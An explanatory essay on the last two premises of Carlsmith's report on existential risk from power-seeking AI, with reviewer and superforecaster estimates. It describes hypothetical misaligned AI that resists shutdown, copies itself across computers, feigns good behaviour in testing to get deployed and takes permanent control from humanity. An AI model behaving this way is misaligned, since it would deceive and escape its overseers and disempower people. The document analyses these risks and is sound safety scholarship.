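# The last two premises of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

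## The six-premise argument and the people who reviewed it

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, examines whether advanced AI systems that nobody meant to put in charge could take power from humanity and keep it. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that funds work on risks from AI. He made a draft public in April 2021 and posted the report on the preprint server arXiv in June 2022. It was part of Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations series, though Carlsmith presented the conclusions as his own and not the organization's. He condensed the report in *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) published in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection of some thirty chapters on the view that improving the long-term future is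 a key moral priority.

Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had each written a well-known book about this worry before Carlsmith's 2021 report. Carlsmith's contribution was to break the case into a chain of separate claims and give a probability for each, so that a reader who rejected the conclusion could point to the claim they disputed. He thought rough numbers were better than phrases such as "significant risk", which people can agree on while meaning very different things. He also warned that his premises were too loosely worded for a prediction market and that the numbers "should be held very lightly".

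An existential catastrophe, in the sense Carlsmith borrows from the philosopher Toby Ord, is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization. Extinction is one form of it. In plain words, the six premises and his 2021 probabilities are as follows. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power would let them do (65%).
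2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems of this kind that would not seek power against their designers' intentions than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars (65%).
5. This power-seeking will grow to the point of permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity (40%).
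6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The six numbers multiply to about 5%, but Carlsmith had raised his estimate to above 10% by May 2022. The deadline applies to every step, so a takeover in 2071 would not count. Carlsmith notes that his numbers would be higher with a later deadline.

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. In a sample of 1,000 possible futures up to 2070, drawn in proportion to how likely Carlsmith thought them in 2021, the systems in premise 1 become feasible in 650. Premise 2 holds in 80% of those 650, or 520. Premise 3 holds in 40% of the 520, or 208, and premise 4 in 65% of the 208, or about 135. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 applies only to those 135 futures, which makes about 54.

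Someone can therefore find the story as a whole far-fetched and still give premise 5 a high probability. One of the report's reviewers, an anonymous software engineer, thought there was only a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage even if the first three premises held, but a 90% chance that humanity would lose control for good if such damage occurred (premise 5).

### What counts as a power-seeking system

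Carlsmith calls the systems in premise 1 APS systems, after three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

Carlsmith says a system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system need not match humans at everything, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. He set this threshold low on purpose, and he concedes that some systems that meet it would not be very threatening even in large numbers. This matters for premise 5 because the AI systems that have done the damage by then could be superhuman hackers or strategists and still be mediocre at much else.

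Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A thermostat doesn't do this. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, does, because it looks ahead through possible moves and picks those that lead to a win. But AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans.

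Misaligned power-seeking also needs a careful definition. Carlsmith calls behavior misaligned when a system's designers did not intend it and it arises from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a stock is incompetent, but if it was pursuing a goal other than the one its owners wanted, it is misaligned. A misaligned system may still not be seeking power. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one during certain storms. People in the other town could suffer badly, but the system is not trying to extend its control and will not resist when engineers step in. It would be seeking power in the relevant sense if it broke into outside computers to improve its calculations or fought attempts to remove it from the grid.

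Carlsmith restricts the argument to power-seeking because he finds it hard to see how other failures could reach an existential scale. A system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing position allows, and people can switch it off, whereas a power-seeking system has reason to gain more power and prevent correction. He expects AI systems that plan toward flawed objectives to seek power by default, because money, computing power and continued existence are useful for almost any goal. The six premises do not cover other dangers, such as people using obedient AI systems to seize power.

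### The world in which premise 5 is asked

By the time premise 5 comes up, four things have already happened, and each of them shapes the answer.

APS systems can be built at a price people will pay, and the incentives to build them are strong. Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would be as happy with a fireproof one. Similarly, developers might build strategic planners because they want them, or because the most efficient training methods happen to produce them. Nothing in premise 4 removes these incentives, so some company or government may still see a use for the next system after a trillion dollars of damage.

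Carlsmith's third premise is that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look good. He counts a system as safe if it does not seek power in response to the inputs it will in fact receive, even if it would behave badly in other physically possible circumstances. Safety may still be possible, but a developer who wants it faces a much harder job than a rival who settles for a system that passes its tests and makes money. Some rivals may not know that their system is dangerous, because a system with long-term goals could behave well in testing in order to get deployed.

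And deployed systems have caused what can be called high-impact failures. Carlsmith supplies some yardsticks for the $1 trillion threshold, all but the last in 2021 dollars:

| Event | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | $160 billion |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident | $770 billion |
| Threshold in premise 4 | $1 trillion |
| Covid-19, United States only | $16 trillion |

The Covid-19 figure is an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers. The threshold amounts to about six Katrinas, or somewhat more than one Chernobyl, and to about a sixteenth of what the pandemic cost a single country. The premise adds up the damage from all the systems involved, so either one very bad event or a series of them could reach the threshold, and civilization has survived worse. The threshold measures harm, not control. People could shut down every system responsible after it was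 passed, which would make premise 4 true and premise 5 false. This difference between the premises is the main reason Carlsmith gives premise 5 a probability below one half.

Carlsmith expected weaker AI systems to try to gain power, and get caught, well before any system did damage on this scale. He calls such incidents warning shots. They are one of his reasons for giving premise 4 only 65%, because for the premise to hold, people must have seen the warnings and failed to respond adequately. Compared with the full thousand, the 135 futures therefore include a larger share of worlds where the technical problem was hard, developers took risks anyway, and institutions had already been slow at least once. The probability for premise 5 applies only to these 135 futures, so a reader who pictures the institutions of an average future is estimating something else.

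### The reviewers

Two groups of people have worked through the six premises and published their own numbers.

Open Philanthropy asked for the first set of reviews. Carlsmith (2021) posted them that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with his replies inserted in several, and added more reviews in 2022 and 2023. Twelve are now public. Four are by philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Nate Soares, another reviewer, leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long associated with pessimism about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are known for forecasting AI progress, and Neel Nanda for research on the inner workings of neural networks. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel had both written on risks from advanced technology. The other two reviewers, the software engineer already mentioned and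 an academic computer scientist, are anonymous. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

Reviewers were surveyed on the probability of each premise and the overall probability of catastrophe by 2070, which did not have to equal the product of the premise probabilities. Soares merged the last three premises into one and gave the combined premise 95%. Wallace left premise 6 blank. The computer scientist answered it, but Carlsmith suspected a misreading. That leaves eleven separate answers on premise 5 and ten on premise 6, including the computer scientist's doubtful one. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers for what they might have to say about the argument, so the spread of their answers does not show what experts in general believe.

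They also disagreed widely about how likely premises 1 to 4, which premise 5 takes as given, were to be true. Thorstad, who later co-edited the volume in which the shorter version appeared, gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%. Multiplying his first four answers gives a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that all four premises hold, while Kokotajlo's answers give 47%. Carlsmith acknowledges that people find it hard to suppose the earlier premises true and revise everything else they believe to match. This is presumably hardest for those who find the earlier premises least plausible, so a low answer on premise 5 from such a reviewer may partly reflect doubts about premises 1 to 4 that they were asked to set aside.

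The second group consists of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have them review the report. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, had suggested the idea. Twenty-one superforecasters took part at first, ten labeled AI experts and eleven non-experts. Their survey was nearly the same as the earlier one, but had an extra question on whether multiplying six probabilities had led them to a different total from the one they would have given directly. This question checked for the "multiple-stage fallacy", the alleged error of reaching too low a probability by splitting a claim into many steps. They also forecast when AI would reach general human ability, and how likely such AI was to end or permanently curtail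 humanity's prospects.

In September 2022 the forecasters answered alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters could add their own. A last round of updates followed in May 2023. The published result for each premise is the median of everyone's latest forecast at that point.

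On the first four premises the discussion changed the medians only moderately:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |

By the end, the superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that dangerous systems would be feasible, sought after and hard to make safe, but much less likely that those systems would do great damage. Their medians for premises 5 and 6 started below his and fell much further between the two rounds. It is hard to tell how much of that fall was due to persuasion, because the 2023 medians came from a different set of people than the twenty-one who had answered alone.

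## Whether harmful power-seeking by AI would grow into permanent human disempowerment

Premise 5, which Carlsmith put at 40%, is that some of the misaligned power-seeking in premise 4 will grow, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. Only "some" of the power-seeking has to grow this far, so the premise could come true even if people defeated most of the misaligned systems. "In aggregate" means that the systems' combined effect counts, even if no single system achieves much alone. "Permanently" excludes a decade of disempowerment followed by a recovery. It also makes the premise hard to check, since an observer in 2070 would have to judge whether humans could ever regain control. "Nearly all" allows for a few people who still have some power. Disempowerment doesn't require extinction, because people could stay alive and have no real say in what happened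 to them.

Carlsmith thinks humans could end up in roughly the position chimpanzees are in now, under either one dominant AI or many rival ones. Chimpanzees have very little power compared with humans, even though no single person or institution rules the world and humans constantly compete with one another. Carlsmith would consider the human position "tenuous" if nearly all of the most capable systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and those systems drove most scientific, technological and economic growth.

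Ben Levinstein, a philosopher who reviewed the report, wanted it to pay more attention to the possibility that humans would give AI power voluntarily. Premise 5 covers only some of these cases. If companies and governments delegated one decision after another to AI because it decided better, and no system ever sought more power than its designers intended, humans might end up with little control, but premise 5 would be false.

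The premise covers systems that want power and get it by being useful. Carlsmith imagines that scientists engineer chimpanzees smarter than people and reward them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines or planning election campaigns. Some people would use the chimps despite the danger, and those who refused would lose elections and markets to those who didn't. The chimps would gain influence because people wanted their work, and sooner or later some of them would see a chance to get more food by taking power than by cooperating.

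### Why people might regain control

Correction, in Carlsmith's sense, means noticing misaligned power-seeking and stopping the system from gaining or keeping the power it seeks. This can be easy, as when a lab notices that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to get rid of.

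Carlsmith sees several obstacles to a power-seeking AI system permanently disempowering humanity. An AI that outperforms the best individual experts may still be no match for a large organization of people with good technology, including AI that does what they want. To improve itself, the system may need computing hardware, data, and experiments that take time in the physical world. Laboratories and factories are hard to hide. Even a system that excels at hacking has to get past the defenses of its time, which other AI systems may be running. Misaligned systems with different goals may also obstruct one another.

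Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI failures will become more severe while people still manage to contain them, and that each will lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. A frightening enough failure might lead to a worldwide ban on some kinds of system, even if nobody would have considered such a ban before. He points out that accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps too much. Nuclear weapons have spread less than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950, and societies have refrained from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

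Cloning is the weakest of these precedents because hardly anyone loses a market or a war by giving it up, whereas premise 2 assumes strong incentives to build APS systems. Nuclear weapons are a closer match, since they bring military power. Governments have limited their spread but have not eliminated them.

### How correction could fail

Much of the earlier writing on AI risk concerns "take-off", the transition from one level of AI capability to a much higher and more dangerous one. People use the term for transitions that are fast in calendar time, that are sudden compared with past trends, that leave one actor far ahead of everyone else, or that are driven by AI systems speeding up AI research. Carlsmith doesn't assume any of these and thinks serious risk can arise without them. But he does think a fast take-off would make correction harder, because people would have less time to learn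 from failures, society would be in greater upheaval, and a lead of a few months would be a bigger advantage.

Correction could fail in a slow take-off as well, partly because safe methods may cost more or perform worse than unsafe ones, a disadvantage researchers call an "alignment tax". If careful developers use safe methods anyway and reckless ones don't, the careful developers fall behind, and so do the AI systems that people rely on for defense. The more developers there are, the harder it is to get all of them to use safe methods.

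Some failures may also go unnoticed. A system with long-term goals could behave well for years after its release because an open bid for power isn't yet worth the risk. Carlsmith suggests that disruption by other systems could change that, so a trillion dollars of damage might give previously cooperative systems a reason to stop cooperating.

A common reply is that gradual progress would bring plenty of warning. Ben Garfinkel, who later reviewed the report and gave premise 5 a probability of 30%, argued in 2020 that people should notice a real problem well before it became catastrophic, and would then presumably stop. Carlsmith agrees that warning shots would be valuable, especially early ones, but gives three reasons why they may not be enough.

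One reason Carlsmith gives for why warning shots may not prevent disempowerment is that people can recognize a problem without being able to solve it. A developer who penalizes an AI for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that get caught. Another reason is that warning shots may become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not they become safer, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts at power would fail. A drop in incidents would then be ambiguous. Developers might believe they had fixed the problem, or that earlier systems had misbehaved only because they weren't clever enough. Finally, some developers may know the danger and go ahead anyway, for profit or military advantage, or because they think the risk is smaller than others do.

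Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He admits that AI damage might be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it. One reviewer, an anonymous software engineer, objected that far more people can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build advanced AI. The objection is fair as long as building advanced AI takes enormous resources, but Carlsmith expects the number of capable developers to grow.

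People might also decide that correction would do too much damage. If removing a system meant destroying every computer it could have reached, they might offer it a share of power instead. Carlsmith doubts that this arrangement would last, since a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to extend its power and new opportunities to do so.

Carlsmith explains the 40% only briefly. He doesn't think that damage on the scale of premise 4 has to lead to a loss of all human control, particularly in a slow take-off, but he thinks things would look "dire" if the first four premises came true. A lasting solution would probably have to make safe systems easier to build, weaken the incentives to use dangerous ones, or reduce the number of actors able to take the risk. The 40% reflects his judgment that people are somewhat more likely than not to get the problem under control, and he doesn't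 derive it from a model or historical frequency.

### The range of answers

The reviewers disagreed about this premise as much as people can. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave it 20%. Soares, who gave the survey a single answer for the last three premises, put a quick 95% on this one alone in Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

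| Who | Probability of premise 5 |
|---|---|
| Anonymous computer scientist | far below 1% |
| Thorstad | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 median | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% |
| Garfinkel | 30% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 40% |
| Levinstein | 50% |
| Tarsney | 50% |
| Nanda | 64% |
| Wallace | 75% |
| Lifland | 80% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% |
| Soares | 95% |

Eight of the twelve reviewers gave this premise a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Some of them were optimistic overall. The software engineer expected warning shots and the reactions to them to prevent trillion-dollar damage. If the damage happened anyway, those safeguards would already have failed, which presumably explains the engineer's 90%. Eli Lifland thought the report gave too little weight to the problem that any one of many actors could cause a disaster. Neel Nanda would have made the effect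 of warning shots a separate premise.

The superforecasters expected people to recover in nineteen out of twenty such cases. They gave premise 3 a higher probability than Carlsmith did, so their optimism can't come from thinking that safe AI would be easy to build. It must come from what they expected after deployment, either that people would be able to respond or that there would be limits to what the systems could do or would try to do.

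### Whether rivals would keep AI systems in check

Aschenbrenner sees human society as a collection of badly behaved agents who restrain one another. He offers China as an example of a powerful agent with bad aims, a huge military and the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, which its rivals hold in check. Another example is Amazon, whose great power society manages to direct more or less toward useful ends. He expects misaligned AI systems to appear in a world already full of other AI systems, and people could tell some of those to fight the misaligned ones. Governments could also use force against the hardware, with the US Navy stopping shipments of chips and missiles destroying data centers. An AI would need control of all the major militaries to take over, and he finds it implausible that rival countries would all hand theirs to the same system or to very similar ones.

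He also thinks society is, if anything, too cautious about new technology. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over very rare side effects, and no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers, although these could have brought vaccines months earlier.

In his reply to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith imagines several very powerful AI systems competing with each other, each trying to maximize clicks on a different website. None can dominate the others, but humans can no longer compete with any of them, so the balance of power among the systems doesn't help humans. To remain competitive, humans would need either safe AI as capable as the dangerous kind or another advantage that made up for lacking it, such as control of hardware or strong cyberdefenses. Carlsmith regards these other advantages as a temporary fix if AI keeps improving.

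The comparison with China and Amazon has a weakness. States and companies consist of people, and Carlsmith notes in the report that human abilities limit them and human values guide them. Neither would be true of an organization made up entirely of AI.

He also answered the more practical points. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a finished system could be dangerous with only a small share of the world's hardware. Governments might not agree on which data centers to attack, or might not know that they needed to attack any. To defeat one misaligned system with another, people would have to give their own system more resources and freedom. Systems built by different countries could fail together without conspiring, because they will all be unsafe if nobody has found out how to make such systems safe.

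Carlsmith conceded that in a slow take-off he expects complicated bargaining between humans and various AI systems, and that he finds this reassuring. His objection about temporary fixes also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument less than it seems to, because premise 5 has a deadline of 2070. If control of hardware and rivalry between militaries kept humans in power until then, the premise would be false, and researchers would have had decades to work on safety.

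The two men's numbers differ partly because they defined the outcome differently. Aschenbrenner mostly counted only catastrophic disempowerment, and left out cases where AI with slightly wrong goals took over and ran things tolerably well. His number would have been higher than 20% if he had included them.

### How much lies between a trillion dollars and everything

Soares thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He believes what a mind can achieve rises in jumps as the quality of its thinking improves. For example, he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. If AI improves in this way, developers could go from harmless systems to unstoppable ones very quickly, with hardly any time for a mid-sized disaster in between.

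He doesn't expect people to make good use of such a disaster. He calls the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he predicted that even this wouldn't lead to a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Only a handful of academics want to keep that research going, whereas enormous businesses have an interest in AI. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 95% for similar reasons. He thought the right sort of warning could fail to come in many ways, and he doubted that civilization would respond adequately if it did come.

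In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith found the gain-of-function example fairly compelling and said he had been thinking about revising his number for premise 5 to link the two levels of damage more closely. But he had more faith than Soares in the human response. If an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon, and people could stop it only by turning off the entire internet, he would expect bans on research, close international cooperation, and threats to bomb large computing centers. Soares agreed that such an event might change people's minds, but thought it wouldn't happen, because an AI that could do so much harm could probably disempower humanity permanently.

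The disagreement is therefore largely about how wide the middle range is, and the wording of premise 4 counts against Soares. The trillion dollars is a total, so a thousand thefts and outages costing $1 billion each would reach it without any system coming close to world domination, and people would have had a thousand chances to react. The 95% makes sense if the damage comes mainly from one system that has made a great leap in ability. It looks too high for a long series of smaller failures, although people who had failed to prevent a thousand of them might also fail to prevent permanent disempowerment.

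### How much power the systems would want

One could also doubt that AI systems would want so much power. David Thorstad, who gave 0.5% in his review and was skeptical that disempowerment would be permanent, makes this kind of argument in Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims that people tend to conflate: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for AI takeover depends on the last claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", and that its defenders have mostly supported the weaker ones.

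He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, strictly speaking, but not a threat. To be a danger on the scale of premise 5, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything humans stood to lose.

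The philosopher Leonard Dung argues the opposite in a 2024 paper that Thorstad discusses. Dung counts an AI as misaligned if its goals differ from those its designers intended, and he starts from the observation that certain intermediate goals are useful for many final goals. Dung, Carlsmith and others argue that developers will deploy misaligned systems and that these will pursue power to a catastrophic degree. They have some evidence that goals go wrong in training. Developers often reward a rough substitute for what they want, and a goal that worked in training can produce unwanted behavior elsewhere. Researchers trained one program to open chests with keys, and when they put it in a place full of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

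Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple programs, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also argues that mathematical theorems about power-seeking don't show that AI would try to disempower humanity. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is meant to show that for most goals, in a certain sense, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Wanting to keep options open is far from wanting to rule the world.

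The GPT-4o test is weak evidence. It shows that the model can give the answer people approve of, and a dangerous system could do the same. Thorstad says that an AI that wanted to disempower humans would be unlikely to tell them. His point that the degree of power-seeking needs a separate argument is much stronger, because the keys-and-chests example involves nothing close to the indifference to human life that a takeover would seem to require.

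But this objection weakens the earlier premises more than premise 5. Thorstad treats each premise separately, whereas Carlsmith's 40% assumes that AI systems have already sought power and done enormous damage in the process. Premise 5 then concerns whether they would stop there. Carlsmith allows that they might, since training could remove a system's willingness to harm people directly but leave it misaligned in other ways. However, several systems with moderate ambitions, each wanting control of only one industry, could together take over most of the economy.

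## Whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe

Premise 6 is that the permanent disempowerment in premise 5 would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave it 95%, the highest of his six probabilities, though he admitted he hadn't thought about it very much. The premise could be false because people could lose power without dying, and AI systems might do something worthwhile with the power they gained.

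### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to, so a good future need not belong to our species. He deliberately doesn't specify how potential depends on possible futures. A simple approach is to equate it with the value of the best future open to us. An existential catastrophe would then occur when the best remaining future was worth only a small fraction of the best one available before. Carlsmith uses a looser version that counts only the ways civilization could realistically develop, and he invites readers to substitute their own definition.

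Whether an AI takeover destroys potential depends on what it means for a future to be "open". Suppose AI systems take over and could use their power to create a wonderful future, but almost certainly won't. Carlsmith points out that jumping out of a window is open to him in the same sense. If a future counts as open whenever those in charge could choose it, then an AI takeover destroys no potential, but neither does a permanent totalitarian regime, because the regime could always decide to reform itself.

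Using expected value, which weights each future by its probability, avoids this result. Suppose the best future is worth 100, and the AI systems in charge have a 0.1% chance of choosing it and otherwise produce a future worth 1. The best future is still possible, so on the simple approach humanity has lost nothing, but the expected value is only about 1.1. If it was 50 before the takeover, almost all of it has been lost, but if it was 2, because humans would probably have wasted their chances anyway, less than half has been lost. On this definition, premise 6 depends on how well humans would have done if they had stayed in charge, and Carlsmith and his reviewers disagree about that.

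If an existential catastrophe is a drop in the expected value of the future, then discovering that the universe is much smaller than scientists thought could be one. This definition also requires a choice between a person's snap judgment of the probabilities and the view they would hold after six months of thought. Carlsmith doesn't solve these problems. However, his word "realistically" does seem to exclude futures that AI systems could choose but have almost no chance of choosing, and premise 6 needs some such restriction to be plausible.

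Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects a takeover by misaligned AI to kill a large fraction of people but thinks extinction is unlikely. He also doubts that people should act very differently now if a takeover would have a 90% chance of causing extinction rather than a 10% chance. That makes sense if most of the loss comes from losing control of the long-term future, though the difference would be enormous for the people alive at the time.

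Some writers use the term more broadly. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, counts as existential risks even scenarios in which humans "lose the ability to make meaningful choices and control their own destiny". Premise 6 is true almost by definition under that usage, but under Ord's and Carlsmith's it is a claim about how much good the future would lose, which someone could reasonably deny.

### Whether AI systems would come to want good things

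The premise would be false if sufficiently intelligent minds all came to want what is right, whatever their makers had intended. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad reason for optimism. Suppose programmers build a sophisticated AI to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but won't lead it to see that it ought to win or reduce poverty instead, even after it has learned what humans mean by "good".

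The example shows that a system can be intelligent without having good values. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" generalizes this point, holding that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. But Carlsmith concedes, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, that the thesis allows for strong correlations between intelligence and goals in practice. The chess program has the goal its programmers gave it, whereas a system whose goals emerge from training might end up with very different ones, and we can't infer them from the example.

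Aschenbrenner thought it quite plausible that AI would have better values than people do. Evolution is a crude process that selects for reproduction, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and he saw no clear reason why training an AI should turn out differently. He also thought a smarter mind was more likely to know what is right. Carlsmith replied that he doesn't think training a system to maximize clicks on a website would give it something like human morality. In his view, the right values for humans to pursue are closely related to what humans happen to care about, and he sees no reason why misaligned AI should care about the same things.

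Part of this dispute is about the nature of morality, and no experiment on AI will settle it. Someone who believes in moral truths that don't depend on human concerns can't accept Carlsmith's last argument as it stands. But to reject premise 6, they would also have to assume that whoever discovers these truths will want to act on them, even though plenty of people do things they know are wrong.

AI systems might also behave well for strategic reasons, as traders keep their promises because they want to do business again. Carlsmith takes this more seriously, but he doubts that it would protect those who have little to offer or threaten. Intelligent, strategic humans have committed many atrocities. Premise 6 concerns a situation in which AI systems are already far more powerful than people, so people would have to rely on the systems' cooperation when the systems had the least to gain from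 it.

Garfinkel suggested that competition could produce convergence as well. If some kinds of AI outcompete others, the survivors may all have certain traits, whether or not researchers learn to control AI systems' goals. Disempowerment might then be a smaller loss, because humans would never have gotten a much better future anyway, but the resulting future would be no better.

### How far wrong the goals would be

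Aschenbrenner also argued that the worst AI systems are the least likely to disempower humanity (premise 5). People would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and would probably win, as the Allies did against the Nazis. They would resist less if its goals were only slightly wrong, so most of the systems that succeeded would be of this kind. He imagined an AI that maximizes GDP as intended, rather than by falsifying the statistics. It might neglect opera, but he thought society already did something close to maximizing GDP, and that the AI might do better, for example by settling space. In his view, a takeover would most likely resemble a victory by a political party one dislikes.

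Carlsmith disagreed about both the filter and the example. He thinks that in most futures where premise 5 is true, people will have wanted to stop the AI systems but been unable to. He also suspects that human values are fragile, meaning that a future shaped by slightly different goals could lack almost everything people care about. GDP and human welfare tend to rise together today, but an extremely powerful system that pursued GDP alone would probably find ways to raise it that did people no good. Goals unrelated to what matters to humans would be enough to cause this, even if they weren't evil.

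If values are that fragile, however, one person's values might be disastrous by another's standards. Carlsmith told Aschenbrenner that he wanted to think more about this, and he did so in a 2024 essay series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. The worry makes human control look less valuable without making AI control look any better. Dale and Saad go further in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, arguing that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. If so, the future humans would lose through disempowerment might not be worth much. Carlsmith's 95% estimate depends on his more hopeful view of what people would choose with good advice from AI.

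### Whether AI successors could be as good as humans

A future without humans in charge might contain a great deal of happiness if the AI systems were conscious and their lives went well. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but doesn't examine it. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered it in 2018 in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He observed that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He didn't share this feeling, and thought comparing AI to the corporations people create was as accurate as comparing it to the children they raise.

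A later essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, defends the more hopeful view. It suggests that many people expect little value from unaligned AI because they have in mind the stereotype of a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The essay argues that people too readily assume AI systems will have alien or random preferences unless developers make extraordinary efforts to prevent it. It judges the future from a utilitarian perspective, on which a happy AI's life could count as much as a happy human's.

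This is a good reason not to treat paperclips as the default, but it isn't enough to show that premise 6 is false. That would also require some reason to expect the particular systems that took over to be conscious and have good lives. Under premises 4 and 5, those systems have caused enormous damage and taken power that nobody meant them to have. This suggests that they care little about humans, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they feel anything or are happy.

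*IABIED Book Review* describes a more extreme position, held by "AI successionists", who think growing intelligence is the natural course of the universe and should continue even if it leads to human extinction. They compare AI replacing humans to humans coming after chimpanzees. But premise 6 is about value, and one kind of creature isn't better than another just because it came later.

### Losing power and giving it away

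Carlsmith stresses that premise 6 concerns unintended disempowerment. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AI, and he thinks sharing power with it may turn out to be right. But he wants people to choose this deliberately, understanding what they are doing, rather than have AI systems force it on them.

Carlsmith also worries about how people treat AI. Sophisticated systems might be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and might have just claims to political rights or autonomy. Training, confining and using them could then seriously wrong them, and Carlsmith says we have very little idea how to tell which systems deserve what kind of concern. He sees this as another reason to get their goals right, since it is easier to justify working with an AI that wants to do what people ask than forcing an unwilling one to do it. Bradley and Saad (2025),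 in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and being endangered by them.

How humans lose power doesn't by itself determine how good the future will be, since a takeover that wrongs everyone alive could still lead to a good world, and a careful, democratic handover could be a terrible mistake. Whether humans chose to give up power matters to premise 6 mainly as evidence about the outcome, because an accident is less likely to turn out well than a decision people have thought through.

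Garfinkel pointed out that humans may never be willing to give up power, in which case AI could gain it only by accident, and that this might be better than AI never gaining it. If humans kept power, they might enslave AI systems, keep their numbers far below the ideal, or create many whose experiences were bad. Tarsney likewise thought it plausible that, in the futures where AI disempowers humanity, people should have given it power but didn't.

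### Four possible futures

Suppose first that AI systems keep humans safe and comfortable but give them no say. Garfinkel compared a mild version of this to a benign dictatorship and wasn't sure it counted as disempowerment. Carlsmith replied that it didn't if humans could still direct large amounts of resources as they wished. Apart from death or imprisonment, he fears that people will lose resources and opportunities on a cosmic scale. Comfortable lives on Earth would make up for little of that loss, so his verdict would depend on what the AI systems did with the rest of those resources. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would find this future sad, perhaps humiliating, but not catastrophic.

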